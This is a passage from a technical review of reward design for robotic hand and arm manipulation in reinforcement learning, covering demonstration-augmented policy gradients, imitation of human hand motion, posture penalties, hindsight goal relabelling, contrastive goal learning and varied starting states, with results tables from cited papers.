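Without demonstrations, a sparse reward was enough only for the pen task. On the other tasks, random exploration never succeeded. The researchers then wrote shaped rewards that included hints about how to do each task. (The formulas are on the project's website, not in the paper.) With the shaped rewards, the natural policy gradient algorithm reached high success rates on all four tasks, but another learning algorithm, DDPG, failed despite considerable tuning.

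For the version with demonstrations, the team collected 25 successful examples per task and went back to the sparse reward. People wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset demonstrated three of the tasks in the simulator. The pen task was too difficult without a sense of touch, so its examples came from a policy trained for a long time on a shaped reward.

The method, called demonstration augmented policy gradient or DAPG, uses the examples twice. It first trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions, which is known as behaviour cloning. The copies were usually unsuccessful. With the hammer, for instance, they could often pick it up but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, with an extra term in each update:

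g = Σ ∇ln π(a|s) A(s, a) + Σ ∇ln π(a|s) w

The first sum covers the policy's own attempts and the second covers the demonstrations. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ln π(a|s) is the change to the network that makes this action more likely. A is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. The first sum therefore makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The second makes every demonstrated action more likely, with a weight of

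w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (the largest advantage among the policy's own actions)

where k is the number of updates so far. If the largest advantage stays the same, the weight halves about every 14 updates. By update 52, when the relocation policy reached 90% success, it would be down to 7% of its starting value.

Fading out the extra term makes sense because the demonstrations are better than the policy at first but may not be later. The term also changes the update but not the reward, so the policy cannot gain reward by imitating the demonstrations instead of doing the task.

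The next table shows how much robot time each method needed to reach 90% success. The times include only the attempts, at 200 two-second attempts per update.

| Task | Demonstrations, sparse reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 5.8 hours | 98 hours | Never |
| Hammer | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | Never |
| Door | 4.7 hours | 16 hours | Never |
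| Pen | 3.3 hours | 96 hours | 322 hours |

Compared with the shaped reward, demonstrations made learning about 17 times faster for relocation, 8 times for the hammer, 3.5 times for the door and 29 times for the pen. (The paper's text gives "almost 30 times" for relocation, but its table doesn't support that.) The pen, which had the largest gain, was the only task whose demonstrations came from a trained policy instead of people, and that figure excludes the time spent training the policy.

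### Did demonstrations make the motions better?

Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the motions learned from shaped rewards as erratic. Their pictures show odd finger positions during a pickup, a strange grip on the hammer and an awkward use of the wrist to undo the latch. The policies trained with demonstrations produced more humanlike motions. The researchers support this with pictures and video because they found the quality of a motion hard to express mathematically.

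The researchers measured robustness by training relocation policies on a single object and then changing its size and mass. The policy trained on the shaped reward often failed on the new versions, while the DAPG policy succeeded on many more of them. When they trained on a range of sizes and masses, DAPG became even more robust, but the shaped reward no longer produced a working policy in a comparable time.

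They attribute the difference to the robust strategies that people use. This is plausible, but the DAPG policy was trained with demonstrations and a sparse reward, while the other was trained with a shaped reward and no demonstrations. Some of the brittleness could therefore have come from the shaped reward. A third policy, trained with demonstrations and the shaped reward, would have helped to separate the two effects.

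*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to that test. The researchers trained directly on real hands, mostly a three-fingered claw that cost less than $2,500 to build. People recorded 20 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's fingers by hand. The paper gives one dense reward for each task, so the demonstrations are probably the only difference between the versions trained with and without them. With demonstrations, the time needed to succeed in all ten test trials fell from 7.4 hours to 3.0 for turning a valve, and from 4.1 to 1.5 for flipping a box.

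The motions learned with demonstrations were gentler, again judging by video. On the valve task, the DAPG policy coped better when the valve started at a different angle, but worse as the researchers added random noise to its observations and actions. Demonstrations therefore don't make a policy robust in general, and a designer has to test the policy under the changes the robot will meet.

The policies trained from scratch also ran on the real claw, because they had learned on it. Motions that a real hand can't perform are mainly a problem when training in simulation.

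### Rewards for following a human hand

DAPG requires demonstrations that include the actions the robot should take. A recording of a bare human hand contains only positions, so later methods retarget it, which means converting it into a motion for the robot hand, and reward the policy for following that motion.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ManipTrans*, do this in two stages. First, a policy learns to copy hand motions without any object. Its main reward is

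Σ wᵢ × e^(−λᵢdᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between a point on the robot hand and the matching point on the human hand. The sum covers 21 points, with the most emphasis on the fingertips, especially those of the thumb, index and middle fingers. A penalty on motor power, which is joint speed multiplied by torque, discourages jerky movement.

In the second stage, another policy adds small corrections so that the hand can handle the object. This policy is trained with the imitation reward, plus rewards for moving the object along its recorded path and for pressing on it where the human did. The simulation starts with no gravity and high friction, which makes the object easy to hold, and both gradually return to normal.

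| Method | One-handed success | Two-handed success | Average joint position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the retargeted motion | 4.6% | 0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 34.3% | 12.1% | 2.96 cm |
| Retargeted motion plus learned corrections | 47.8% | 13.9% | 2.54 cm |
| ManipTrans | 58.1% | 39.5% | 2.15 cm |

The first row shows why copying alone isn't enough. A small error in a fingertip's position hardly changes how the hand looks, but it can make the finger miss the object. The joint errors cover only successful attempts, and an attempt counts as successful only if the hand stays within a loose limit of 8 cm per joint, on average, from the human's.

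Li and colleagues also replayed some of the motions on a pair of real hands, including opening a toothpaste tube. The simulated hands had 12 motors each and the real ones only 6, so software first had to find joint angles for the real hands that kept the fingertips in roughly the right places. The paper shows that the motions can work on real hands but gives no success rate for them.

*DexMachina* (Mandi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives imitation a smaller role. Its tasks use two hands and hinged objects, such as a waffle iron that the robot has to open and close in mid-air. At the start of training, the simulator pulls the object along its recorded path with spring-like forces. The object moves correctly as long as the hands don't disturb it, so the policy can improve mainly by copying the human's motion and contacts. As the policy improves, the forces fade and the hands have to move the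 object themselves. The imitation rewards have much smaller weights than the task reward, so the policy can depart from the human motion when it needs to.

On long recordings, the task reward alone did poorly, and adding imitation rewards helped on only some tasks. Adding the fading forces gave clearly better results on nearly all tasks. Mandi and colleagues also tried the ManipTrans schedule of changing gravity, friction and error limits, and found no clear benefit over training without a schedule. They tested it with their own actions and imitation rewards, so the result applies to the schedule and not to ManipTrans as a whole. All their tests were in simulation.

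### When the human motion is the wrong one

The policies in *DexMachina* departed from the recordings. To close a notebook, one type of robot hand followed the human, holding the notebook up with the left hand and closing the cover with the right. The smaller Inspire Hand, which has fewer motors, used both hands to steady the notebook and close it. Hands like this look more human than the larger ones but learned less human-like strategies, because they couldn't perform the original motion. A stronger imitation reward would probably have made their motions look more natural but made them worse at the task.

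Errors in the recording cause a similar conflict. For *DexTaG*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded people picking up a marker pen or a hammer and turning it in the hand ready for use. Because the estimated positions were slightly wrong, the recorded fingertips sometimes did not touch a thin handle even while the person was lifting it. A policy trained to imitate such a recording loses imitation reward when it moves its fingers in to touch the handle.

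The demonstrators' gloves also measured pressure, which the researchers used for two more reward terms. The first gives e^(−50d) for each fingertip that was pressing on the object in the recording, where d is the distance in metres from the matching robot fingertip to the object's surface. A fingertip 2 cm away scores 0.37, and one in contact scores 1. The second compares the pattern of pressure across the robot's whole hand with the human's. The table shows how much of each marker-pen recording the policy followed before its error became too large, averaged over five training runs.

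| Touch rewards | Share of recording completed | Hand-tracking reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 87.5% | 1.86 |
| Fingertip term only | 64.5% | 1.82 |
| Pressure pattern only | 61.5% | 1.77 |
| Fingertip term, with contact guessed from positions | 48.6% | 1.98 |
| Neither | 24.7% | 2.30 |

The policy with no touch rewards had the best hand-tracking score but completed the least. Its score was the best partly because its attempts ended early, so its average mostly covers the easy approach to the pen. An imitation score can still be misleading, since a designer who looked only at the table's last column would choose the worst policy.

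*SynManDex* (2026) generates grasps from human hand poses and adjusts them until the contacts can resist pushes from any direction, a property called force closure. A policy trained on the resulting examples lifted 80.7% of unfamiliar simulated objects. Removing the human poses cut success to 37.1%, while keeping them but removing the force-closure adjustment cut it more, to 22.9%. These policies learned by imitation, so the figures reflect the quality of the examples, not of a reward.

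Other methods copy less of the recording. *Dexplore* (2025) lets the policy explore within a region around the human motion. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on the object's path and takes only one pose from the human hand, just before manipulation starts, to set the robot's starting position. Copying less reduces the problems caused by differences between the human and robot hands, but it also gives the policy more freedom to find an odd posture.

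### Rewards for posture

A reward can also describe the posture directly. Bai and colleagues include a term for this in their grasping reward, partly to guide fingers that have nothing to hold. It is the cosine similarity between the robot's joint angles and the retargeted human ones:

(q · q*) / (|q| |q*|)

where q is the list of current angles and q* is the list of target angles. The result is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions, whatever their size. If the target bends every joint by 60°, a hand with every joint at 30° gets full marks.

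The posture term also penalizes idle fingers only lightly. Suppose a four-fingered hand has 16 joints, each with a target of 45°. If three fingers match the target and the fourth sticks straight out, the score is still 0.87. Assuming an inner weight of 1, correcting that finger would add about 1.3 per step to the complete reward, while lifting the object can add 300. A small weight does keep the term from interfering with the grasp. On 40 tasks, the full system succeeded 77.5% of the time with the Adroit hand, 72.5% with the Allegro and 67.5% with the LEAP, but the researchers didn't test it without the posture term.

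*Closing the Reality Gap* uses a rule that needs no recordings. The simulator exploits it describes include precarious two-finger pinches. In a human hand, neighbouring fingers tend to bend together at the knuckles, but a robot's fingers have separate motors. The paper therefore adds what it calls a four-finger consistency reward, which is in effect a penalty:

w × variance of the four fingers' first joint angles

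If the index finger bends 60° and the other three bend 10°, the variance is 0.14, with angles in radians. The variance is zero if all four bend 40°, but also if all four are straight, so the penalty can't produce a grasp without other rewards. Another penalty keeps the fingers' outer joints near the middle of their range, and two more discourage sudden changes in commands and fast joint movement.

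The consistency rule suits a hand that wraps around an object, which was the aim here. It would hinder a hand gripping a tapered bottle, where angles of 30°, 40°, 50° and 60° might fit best, or one that holds a block with two fingers and presses a button with a third, as in *HANDFUL*. It is also unclear how much the rule helped, because the researchers compared versions with and without their force and torque rewards, but not with and without the consistency penalty, and they also credit their switch to catching with discouraging pinches.

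Another option is to restrict the actions. In *Task-oriented grasping for dexterous robots using postural synergies and reinforcement learning* (2026), the policy controls a few patterns of joint movement extracted from human grasps, instead of every joint separately. The hand wrapped around objects as people do, whereas with full control of the joints it settled into unnatural postures that left some fingers unused. This method needs no imitation reward that could compete with the task, but the hand can't form a grip outside those patterns even when the object needs one. Reducing the patterns to a single dimension lowered the success rate.

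The choice of motor commands may affect jerky motion more than the reward does. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, commanding joint positions caused much less vibration than commanding torques and led to better learning. A penalty on speed made the motion smoother but slowed learning by discouraging exploration. They left the penalty out on the real hands, which still moved safely.

### Putting a number on naturalness

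Most of these papers judge naturalness by eye. *ManipTrans* measures joint error instead, but only against one recording, so a person who picked up the same cup in a different way would score badly.

*Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) scores human-likeness without a reference motion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, is shown a sequence of images of the grasp and rates how closely the hand's motion resembles a typical person's. This is quick and can compare different grips, but the rating is only as reliable as the model, and a grip can look human in pictures without being firm. Using such a score as a reward would bring back the problem of robots learning to fool the observer.

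Their other, more practical measure counts how many fingertips stay more than 2 cm away from parts of the object that the hand shouldn't touch, such as a knife's blade. It doesn't measure how human the hand looks.

Robustness and performance on real hands are easier to measure than appearance. *WinDEX* (2026), which reconstructs hand motion from video, trained policies with the ManipTrans imitator and varied only the human motion that the policies followed. Each policy had to grasp an object, lift it 10 cm and put it down, in ten trials per object on each of two robot hands. *WinDEX*'s motions led to the highest success rates on all five objects with both hands. Ten trials can't establish a small difference, but unlike a video of a graceful hand, they test whether the human data helped the robot do the task.

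## Success-only rewards with goal relabelling or varied starting states

A sparse reward needs no hand-written terms for reaching, gripping or carrying, but a robot that learns from scratch may never receive it. Demonstrations can provide successful examples. Goal relabelling can also provide them by replacing the goal of a failed attempt with one that the attempt did achieve. Designers can also start some attempts partway through the task, only a few movements from success.

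### Relabelling a failed push

The arm that moved its table was using hindsight experience replay, which is based on this kind of goal relabelling. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced the method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). They trained a simulated Fetch arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and carrying it to a target in the air. The reward at each step was 0 if the object was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise.

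The policy takes the goal as an input, so a single network can learn to reach many goals. Training repeats four steps.

1. The software picks a goal and the arm tries to reach it.
2. The software stores every step of the attempt, with the original goal and the reward.
3. It picks a substitute goal that the object did reach, such as its final position. It then recalculates the reward for every step and stores a second copy.
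4. The learning algorithm trains on a random sample from both kinds of copy.

The second copy is still accurate, because the box would have moved the same way whatever the arm was aiming for.

Suppose the box has to move 20 cm to the right and counts as delivered within 7 cm of the target. The arm moves without touching the box for 30 steps, then bumps it and slides it straight ahead at 2 cm per step for five steps. The box then stays about 22 cm from the target until the episode ends at step 50.

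| Steps | Distance the box has moved | Reward per step, original goal | Reward per step, final position as goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 31 | 2 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 32 | 4 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 33–50 | 6 to 10 cm | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | −50 | −31 |

Every step gets the same penalty under the original goal, but the substitute goal gives the bump a higher value than actions that don't lead to success. With the paper's discount of 0.98, an action that never leads to success has a value of −1/(1 − 0.98), or −50. Under the substitute goal, the first push, at step 31, has a value of −1 because success follows on the next step. The policy observes the target's position relative to the box, so what it learns about sliding the box 10 cm ahead can help it slide the box 20 cm to the right.

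Relabelling doesn't help if the arm never touches the box. The substitute goal is then the place where the box already is, so every reward is 0 whatever the arm does. The arm has to move the box by accident before it can learn from relabelled goals. Random arm movements often push a box on a table, but they grasp and lift it much more rarely.

The learning algorithm, DDPG, solved none of the three tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. Relabelling helped even when every episode had the same goal, although training on many goals was faster. It worked best with four or eight substitute goals for each stored step, chosen from positions that the object reached later in the same episode. On a real arm, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, then in all 5 after retraining with noise of about 1 cm in its observations.

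For pick-and-place, though, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers couldn't train a policy otherwise.

### Replacing success with distance

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested whether a dense reward would work better. They replaced the reward of −1 or 0 with

r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p

where g is the target position, and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action. They tried values of 0 and 1 for λ and 1 and 2 for p, which gives four rewards.

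| λ | p | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Negative distance from object to target |
| 0 | 2 | Negative squared distance |
| 1 | 1 | Decrease in distance |
| 1 | 2 | Decrease in squared distance |

None of the distance-based rewards solved pushing, sliding or pick-and-place, with or without goal relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping the long ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

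The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that these rewards measure something quite different from success. For example, under the negative squared distance, which did best of the four, moving the box from 30 cm to 28 cm from the target raises the reward by 0.0116 per step, although the attempt still fails. Moving it from 8 cm to 6 cm turns a failure into a success but raises the reward by only 0.0028 per step, about a quarter as much.

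The other is that the rewards penalize clumsy attempts. If the box is 20 cm from the target and the arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction, the squared distance rises on average from 0.0400 to 0.0425. An arm that can't yet control the box therefore does better by leaving it alone, and in some of the experiments the arm learned not to touch it. The binary reward has no such penalty, because a box 25 cm away earns the same −1 as a box 20 cm away.

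This result is evidence against using the object's distance from its target as nearly the whole reward, but it doesn't settle whether staged rewards work. The four formulas replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, and they had no terms for gripping or lifting. The paper notes that dense rewards for difficult manipulation tasks are usually more complicated, and gives the Lego stacking reward as an example.

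*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, which several of the same researchers published a year later, qualifies that conclusion. It repeated the comparison on revised versions of the tasks and on four kinds of task for a simulated Shadow Hand. The researchers trained DDPG with and without relabelling, on sparse and dense rewards, with five random seeds for each combination.

This time, DDPG with relabelling did learn from the dense reward, though it did better with the sparse one. Without relabelling, DDPG usually learned more easily from the dense reward. On the hand tasks, DDPG without relabelling often learned nothing with either reward, while adding relabelling produced at least partly successful policies on all of them. The pen was the hardest object to manipulate.

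The dense reward for the pushing task was the negative distance, one of the four formulas that had failed in 2017, so the formula alone can't explain the earlier failure. Other parts of the set-up had changed, including the goals for pick-and-place, but the report doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

The report also suggests two reasons why relabelling works better with sparse rewards. First, the network that estimates future reward can learn to distinguish success from failure more easily than it can learn the complicated function of distances and angles that a dense reward requires. Second, a dense reward pushes the policy towards a particular strategy. For example, a hand might do best to grip a block properly before turning it, but a reward based on the block's angle encourages it to start turning straight away.

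Given these results, the choice of reward depends on the learning algorithm. Relabelling already provides frequent successes, so adding a distance term helps less and can still do harm. The distance term is the only source of guidance for an algorithm that doesn't use relabelling.

### Relabelling doesn't find the grasp

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) trained the same arm to pick up a block and take it to a target in the air, but without starting any episodes from a grasp. Relabelling alone failed every time. It could have built on even occasional grips, but random movements almost never produced one.

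*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler remedy, putting some of the targets on the table. The arm can then make progress by pushing the box, and spending time near it presumably makes an accidental lift more likely. However, this makes the success rate harder to interpret, because if half the targets are on the table, a policy that never lifts anything could still succeed half the time.

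Nair and colleagues instead added 100 demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality. Their method penalizes the policy for departing from a demonstrated action, but only when that action has a higher learned value estimate than the policy's own choice. With this method, the arm learned pick-and-place in about a million steps, or six hours of robot time.

The next task was to stack blocks into towers. The sparse reward was 1 only when every block was in place, while the step reward increased by 1 for each block in place. The table gives success rates, and its last column is for a version that started some episodes from states in the demonstrations.

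| Tower and reward | Relabelling alone | Imitation alone | Both, plus reinforcement learning | Same, with demonstration starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 0% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 0% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | – | – | 1% | 54% |
| 4 blocks, step | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 blocks, step | – | – | 49% | 50% |
| 6 blocks, step | – | – | 4% | 32% |

The step reward is a staged reward with one stage per block, and it raised the success rate with four blocks from 1% to 91%. So a reward for partial success was valuable on a long task even with demonstrations and relabelling. However, each method was trained only twice with four or five blocks and once with six.

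The step reward also caused stalling. When the researchers removed the imitation penalty from the four-block task, the policy added one block to the tower and then paused, because another attempt might knock over what it had built. With two blocks in place it earned 1 per step, a third would have raised that to 2, and toppling the second would have lowered it to 0. If there is no second chance, trying is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than half the time. (People found the task hard too. The researchers threw out more than half of their recorded demonstrations because the tower fell as they released a block.)

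*Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, 2026) found the same limit of relabelling with a different kind of algorithm, one that learns both reusable skills and a rule for choosing between them. Relabelling the object's goal wasn't enough for manipulation, because the reward doesn't depend on the robot's own interaction with the object. Adding a second set of substitute goals raised the success rate from under 11% to as much as 90%.

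### Learning from a goal state without a reward

The reward-free method of Liu and colleagues, which needs only an example of the goal state, learns to predict which states tend to follow which actions. One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a). Another turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ(f). The score for the pair is the sum of the products of matching entries:

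φ(s, a) · ψ(f)

Contrastive learning raises the score when f came later in the same episode and lowers it when f was taken from elsewhere. After training, the score estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the robot is to reach f after that action than on average. The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores for the goal.

The score serves as a distance term, but it bases closeness on what tends to happen next, as the stage classifiers in *DrS* do.

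During training, the arm first learned to move its gripper, then to nudge the object, and later to pick it up. This is much the same order as the stages in a hand-written reward, although nobody had specified any stages. Liu and colleagues have no theory of why the method works. It stopped working when they replaced the two networks with one that took the state, action and goal together.

They compared it with three versions of another algorithm, SAC, trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward, a sparse reward, and a sparse reward with relabelling. All three rarely reached the goal. The dense version's reward kept rising during training, so the arm was getting better at earning partial rewards without finishing the task.

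The dense reward did poorly here, but the result comes from one algorithm, SAC, on three tasks. PPO learned most of Meta-World's tasks from the suite's second set of rewards, so hand-written rewards may still be able to teach tasks like these.

A goal state also does not specify how the robot should reach it. In the bin task, one training run produced a policy that reached the goal by pushing the block against the wall of its bin and flicking it into the other bin. Another run produced a policy that reached it by picking the block up and dropping it in gently. A designer who needs a secure grip would have to specify it in some other way.

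*Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) examines why contrastive learning struggles with contact. The robot's actions suddenly start to affect where an object goes when the gripper touches it. Most stored examples come from before or after that moment, so the networks see few examples of the change that matters most.

Their solution is to choose more training examples from around the moment of contact. Each candidate future state gets a weight of

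ε + e^(−|d − c|/(2σ²))

where d is the distance between gripper and object, c is roughly the distance at which they touch, σ sets the width of the window, and ε is a small number that keeps the other states in use. The table gives success rates on four Meta-World tasks, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | SAC with relabelling | Single-goal contrastive learning | With contact weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
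| Peg insertion | 0% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Pick-and-place | 0.4% | 26.6% | 57.0% |
| Push | 0.4% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
| Sweep into a hole | 2.0% | 80.5% | 92.6% |

The largest gain was on pick-and-place, where the arm needs a grasp. On the other tasks, the weighting helped less.

Contact weighting again uses the distance between gripper and object, so it relies on the designer's knowledge that contact matters. But the distance only determines which examples the networks train on. It isn't added to the reward, so the arm can't increase its return by hovering near the object. The paper's reward-based comparisons all used sparse rewards, so the table doesn't show whether contact weighting would beat a good dense reward.

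### Coarse, dense and fading rewards

With a sparse reward, exploration is no longer a problem when training begins with a policy that already succeeds fairly often. Many recent systems start this way, using reinforcement learning to improve a large pretrained model that has learned from demonstrations.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail the reward needs in that situation in *AtomicRL*. They used LIBERO-Long, ten simulated tasks with several subtasks each, and started from a policy trained on relatively few demonstrations. One reward was given only for final success, another added a reward for each finished subtask, and a third added a dense reward from a model that estimates progress. They tested each reward with both PPO and SAPO, their modification of PPO.

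| Reward | Success with PPO | Success with SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Plus finished subtasks | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Plus dense progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Plus dense progress that fades out | – | 89.6% |

SAPO reduces how much a failed subtask counts against the subtasks before it during training. If the robot opens a drawer correctly and then drops the cup that should go inside, the episode gets no reward, and PPO counts the failure partly against the drawer movements. With a SAPO reduction factor of 0.2, for example, the failure would count against those movements only a fifth as much.

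The subtask reward did slightly better than the dense one under SAPO but worse under PPO. If the test used 50 attempts per task, as in the paper's main results, the gap under SAPO is 2 attempts in 500, which could easily be chance, and the gap under PPO is 8, which is also weak evidence. Switching from PPO to SAPO made a much bigger difference, adding 48 successful attempts with the success reward alone.

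So the added detail in the reward made hardly any difference here. The division into subtasks mattered mainly because SAPO used it to attribute failures to particular subtasks. A model still had to detect where each subtask ended, and its errors could distort training much as a bad stage indicator would.

Zhang and colleagues think that dense rewards help most while the policy is weak and may later steer it away from finishing the task. They therefore tried fading the dense reward out, but this improved on the subtask reward by only 0.2 points. Fang and colleagues kept their learned progress reward throughout training when they fine-tuned a pretrained policy on LIBERO. Adding it to the success reward gave results similar to or better than those from the success reward alone.

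In 2020, *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* had already proposed an abrupt switch from a dense reward to a sparse one. On the reaching task, a policy trained with only the sparse reward learned much more slowly and ended at about 95% success. For lifting, the paper's "sparse" reward gave 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it, which this report would call a staged reward without a distance term.

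### Starting along the path to success

Varied starting states can provide much of the guidance that a dense reward would. If an episode begins with a brick just above its place on the stack, even a poor policy will sometimes succeed, and the learning algorithm then assigns that starting state a high value. An episode that begins slightly earlier in the task only has to reach a state that already has a high value, and this process can be repeated back to the beginning of the task. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 that ends the episode, a state ten steps from success has a value of about 0.91 and a state 50 steps away about 0.61. These learned values rise towards the goal much as a distance reward does, but they depend on what the policy can achieve from each state.

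Popov and colleagues tested varied starting states on their Lego task, where the arm had learned nothing from a sparse reward alone. They first tried only two kinds of start, with the brick either on the table or already in the gripper. The sparse reward still failed, although the same starts improved the results with every shaped reward.

In the next experiment, a policy that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps at the beginning of each episode before the learner took over, so episodes started at points along the whole solution. With these starts, the learner mastered stacking from the sparse reward in every training run within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Training with the full composite reward and ordinary starts had taken several times as much experience.

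The million steps don't include training the policy that supplied the starting states, which presumably needed a shaped reward or some other help. A person could supply these states through demonstrations instead, as in Nair and colleagues' block-stacking tasks. Starting from demonstration states raised success on the sparse-reward four-block task from 1% to 54%, but lowered it on most of the easier tasks. Nair and colleagues suggest that these starts expose the learner to too many late, high-reward states, so it overestimates future rewards. Demonstration starts are worth using only when the policy would otherwise get stuck.

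Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generate the starts without a demonstrator. Their system, OmniReset, needs to know which object to move, where it should end up, and the region in which the arm can work. It then prepares four kinds of starting state:

- **Reaching:** the object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is at a random position.
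- **Near the object:** the gripper is close to one of 1,000 computed grasp positions, with its fingers open or closed.
- **Grasped:** the gripper holds the object in the air.
- **Near the goal:** the object is at or close to its final position, for example partly inserted in a hole, with the gripper beside it.

The software discards states in which objects overlap or don't settle properly. Training draws from all four kinds of state throughout, with no schedule from easy starts to hard ones. The policies still learned roughly backwards from the goal, succeeding first from states near it and last from the reaching states.

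The four groups resemble the stages of a grasping reward, but the policy doesn't have to pass through them in order. When the task was to fit a drawer into a cabinet, the arm flipped the drawer over and pushed it in without ever grasping it stably. A reward with a grasp stage would have discouraged this.

OmniReset uses the same reward for every task, and it isn't success-only.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
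|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 1 − tanh(distance from gripper to object/σ) | 0.1 |
| Distance to goal | Average of e^(−position error/σ) and e^(−angle error/σ) | 0.1 |
| Success | 1 if both errors are within their limits | 1 |

The reward also penalizes large or sudden actions, fast joint movement and physically invalid states. The balance between its terms sets it apart. With the object far from its goal, hovering earns at most about 0.1 per step, while a finished task earns up to 1.2. That is about 8% of the maximum, compared with 44% for hovering in robosuite's Lift task.

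Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to the weights had little effect and that the range of starting states mattered much more. Their two ablations varied the number of parallel simulations and the range of grasps. Neither removed the reaching and distance terms, so it remains unclear whether a success reward alone would have been enough.

In simulation, OmniReset did much better than three methods that each had 100 demonstrations. Those methods made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area. With too few parallel simulations, OmniReset's policy learned to finish the task from near the goal but not to do the whole task.

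The trained policies relied on exact object positions. For a real arm, the researchers trained camera-based policies to copy them, using 80,000 simulated attempts.

| Measure | Peg insertion | Screwing in a table leg | Drawer insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Camera policy, simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera policy, real arm | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
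| Camera policy, real arm, first try | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |
| Imitation of 100 real demonstrations | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

On the peg task, the real arm succeeded on its first try only 22% of the time but recovered often enough to reach 85% overall. Training from many awkward positions probably helped, since a dropped or badly held peg looks like one of the starting states. The drawer result shows that much can still go wrong in moving from simulation to a real arm. The researchers attribute that result to small control errors, which matter a great deal when the arm has to flip the drawer.

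Varied starting states don't prevent a policy from exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator either. Yin and colleagues had to connect the simulated gripper's joints rigidly, because a looser model let the policy use bending that the real gripper doesn't allow.

The method also depends on software that can place the robot and object in any chosen state and compute good grasps in advance. The grasp calculations can fail on objects with complicated shapes, and it is not yet known whether the approach extends to two arms or to hands with many fingers. On a real robot, something has to physically move the arm to each starting state. Popov and colleagues' version could still work on a real robot, because a person or an existing policy can carry out the first part of the task before the learner takes over.
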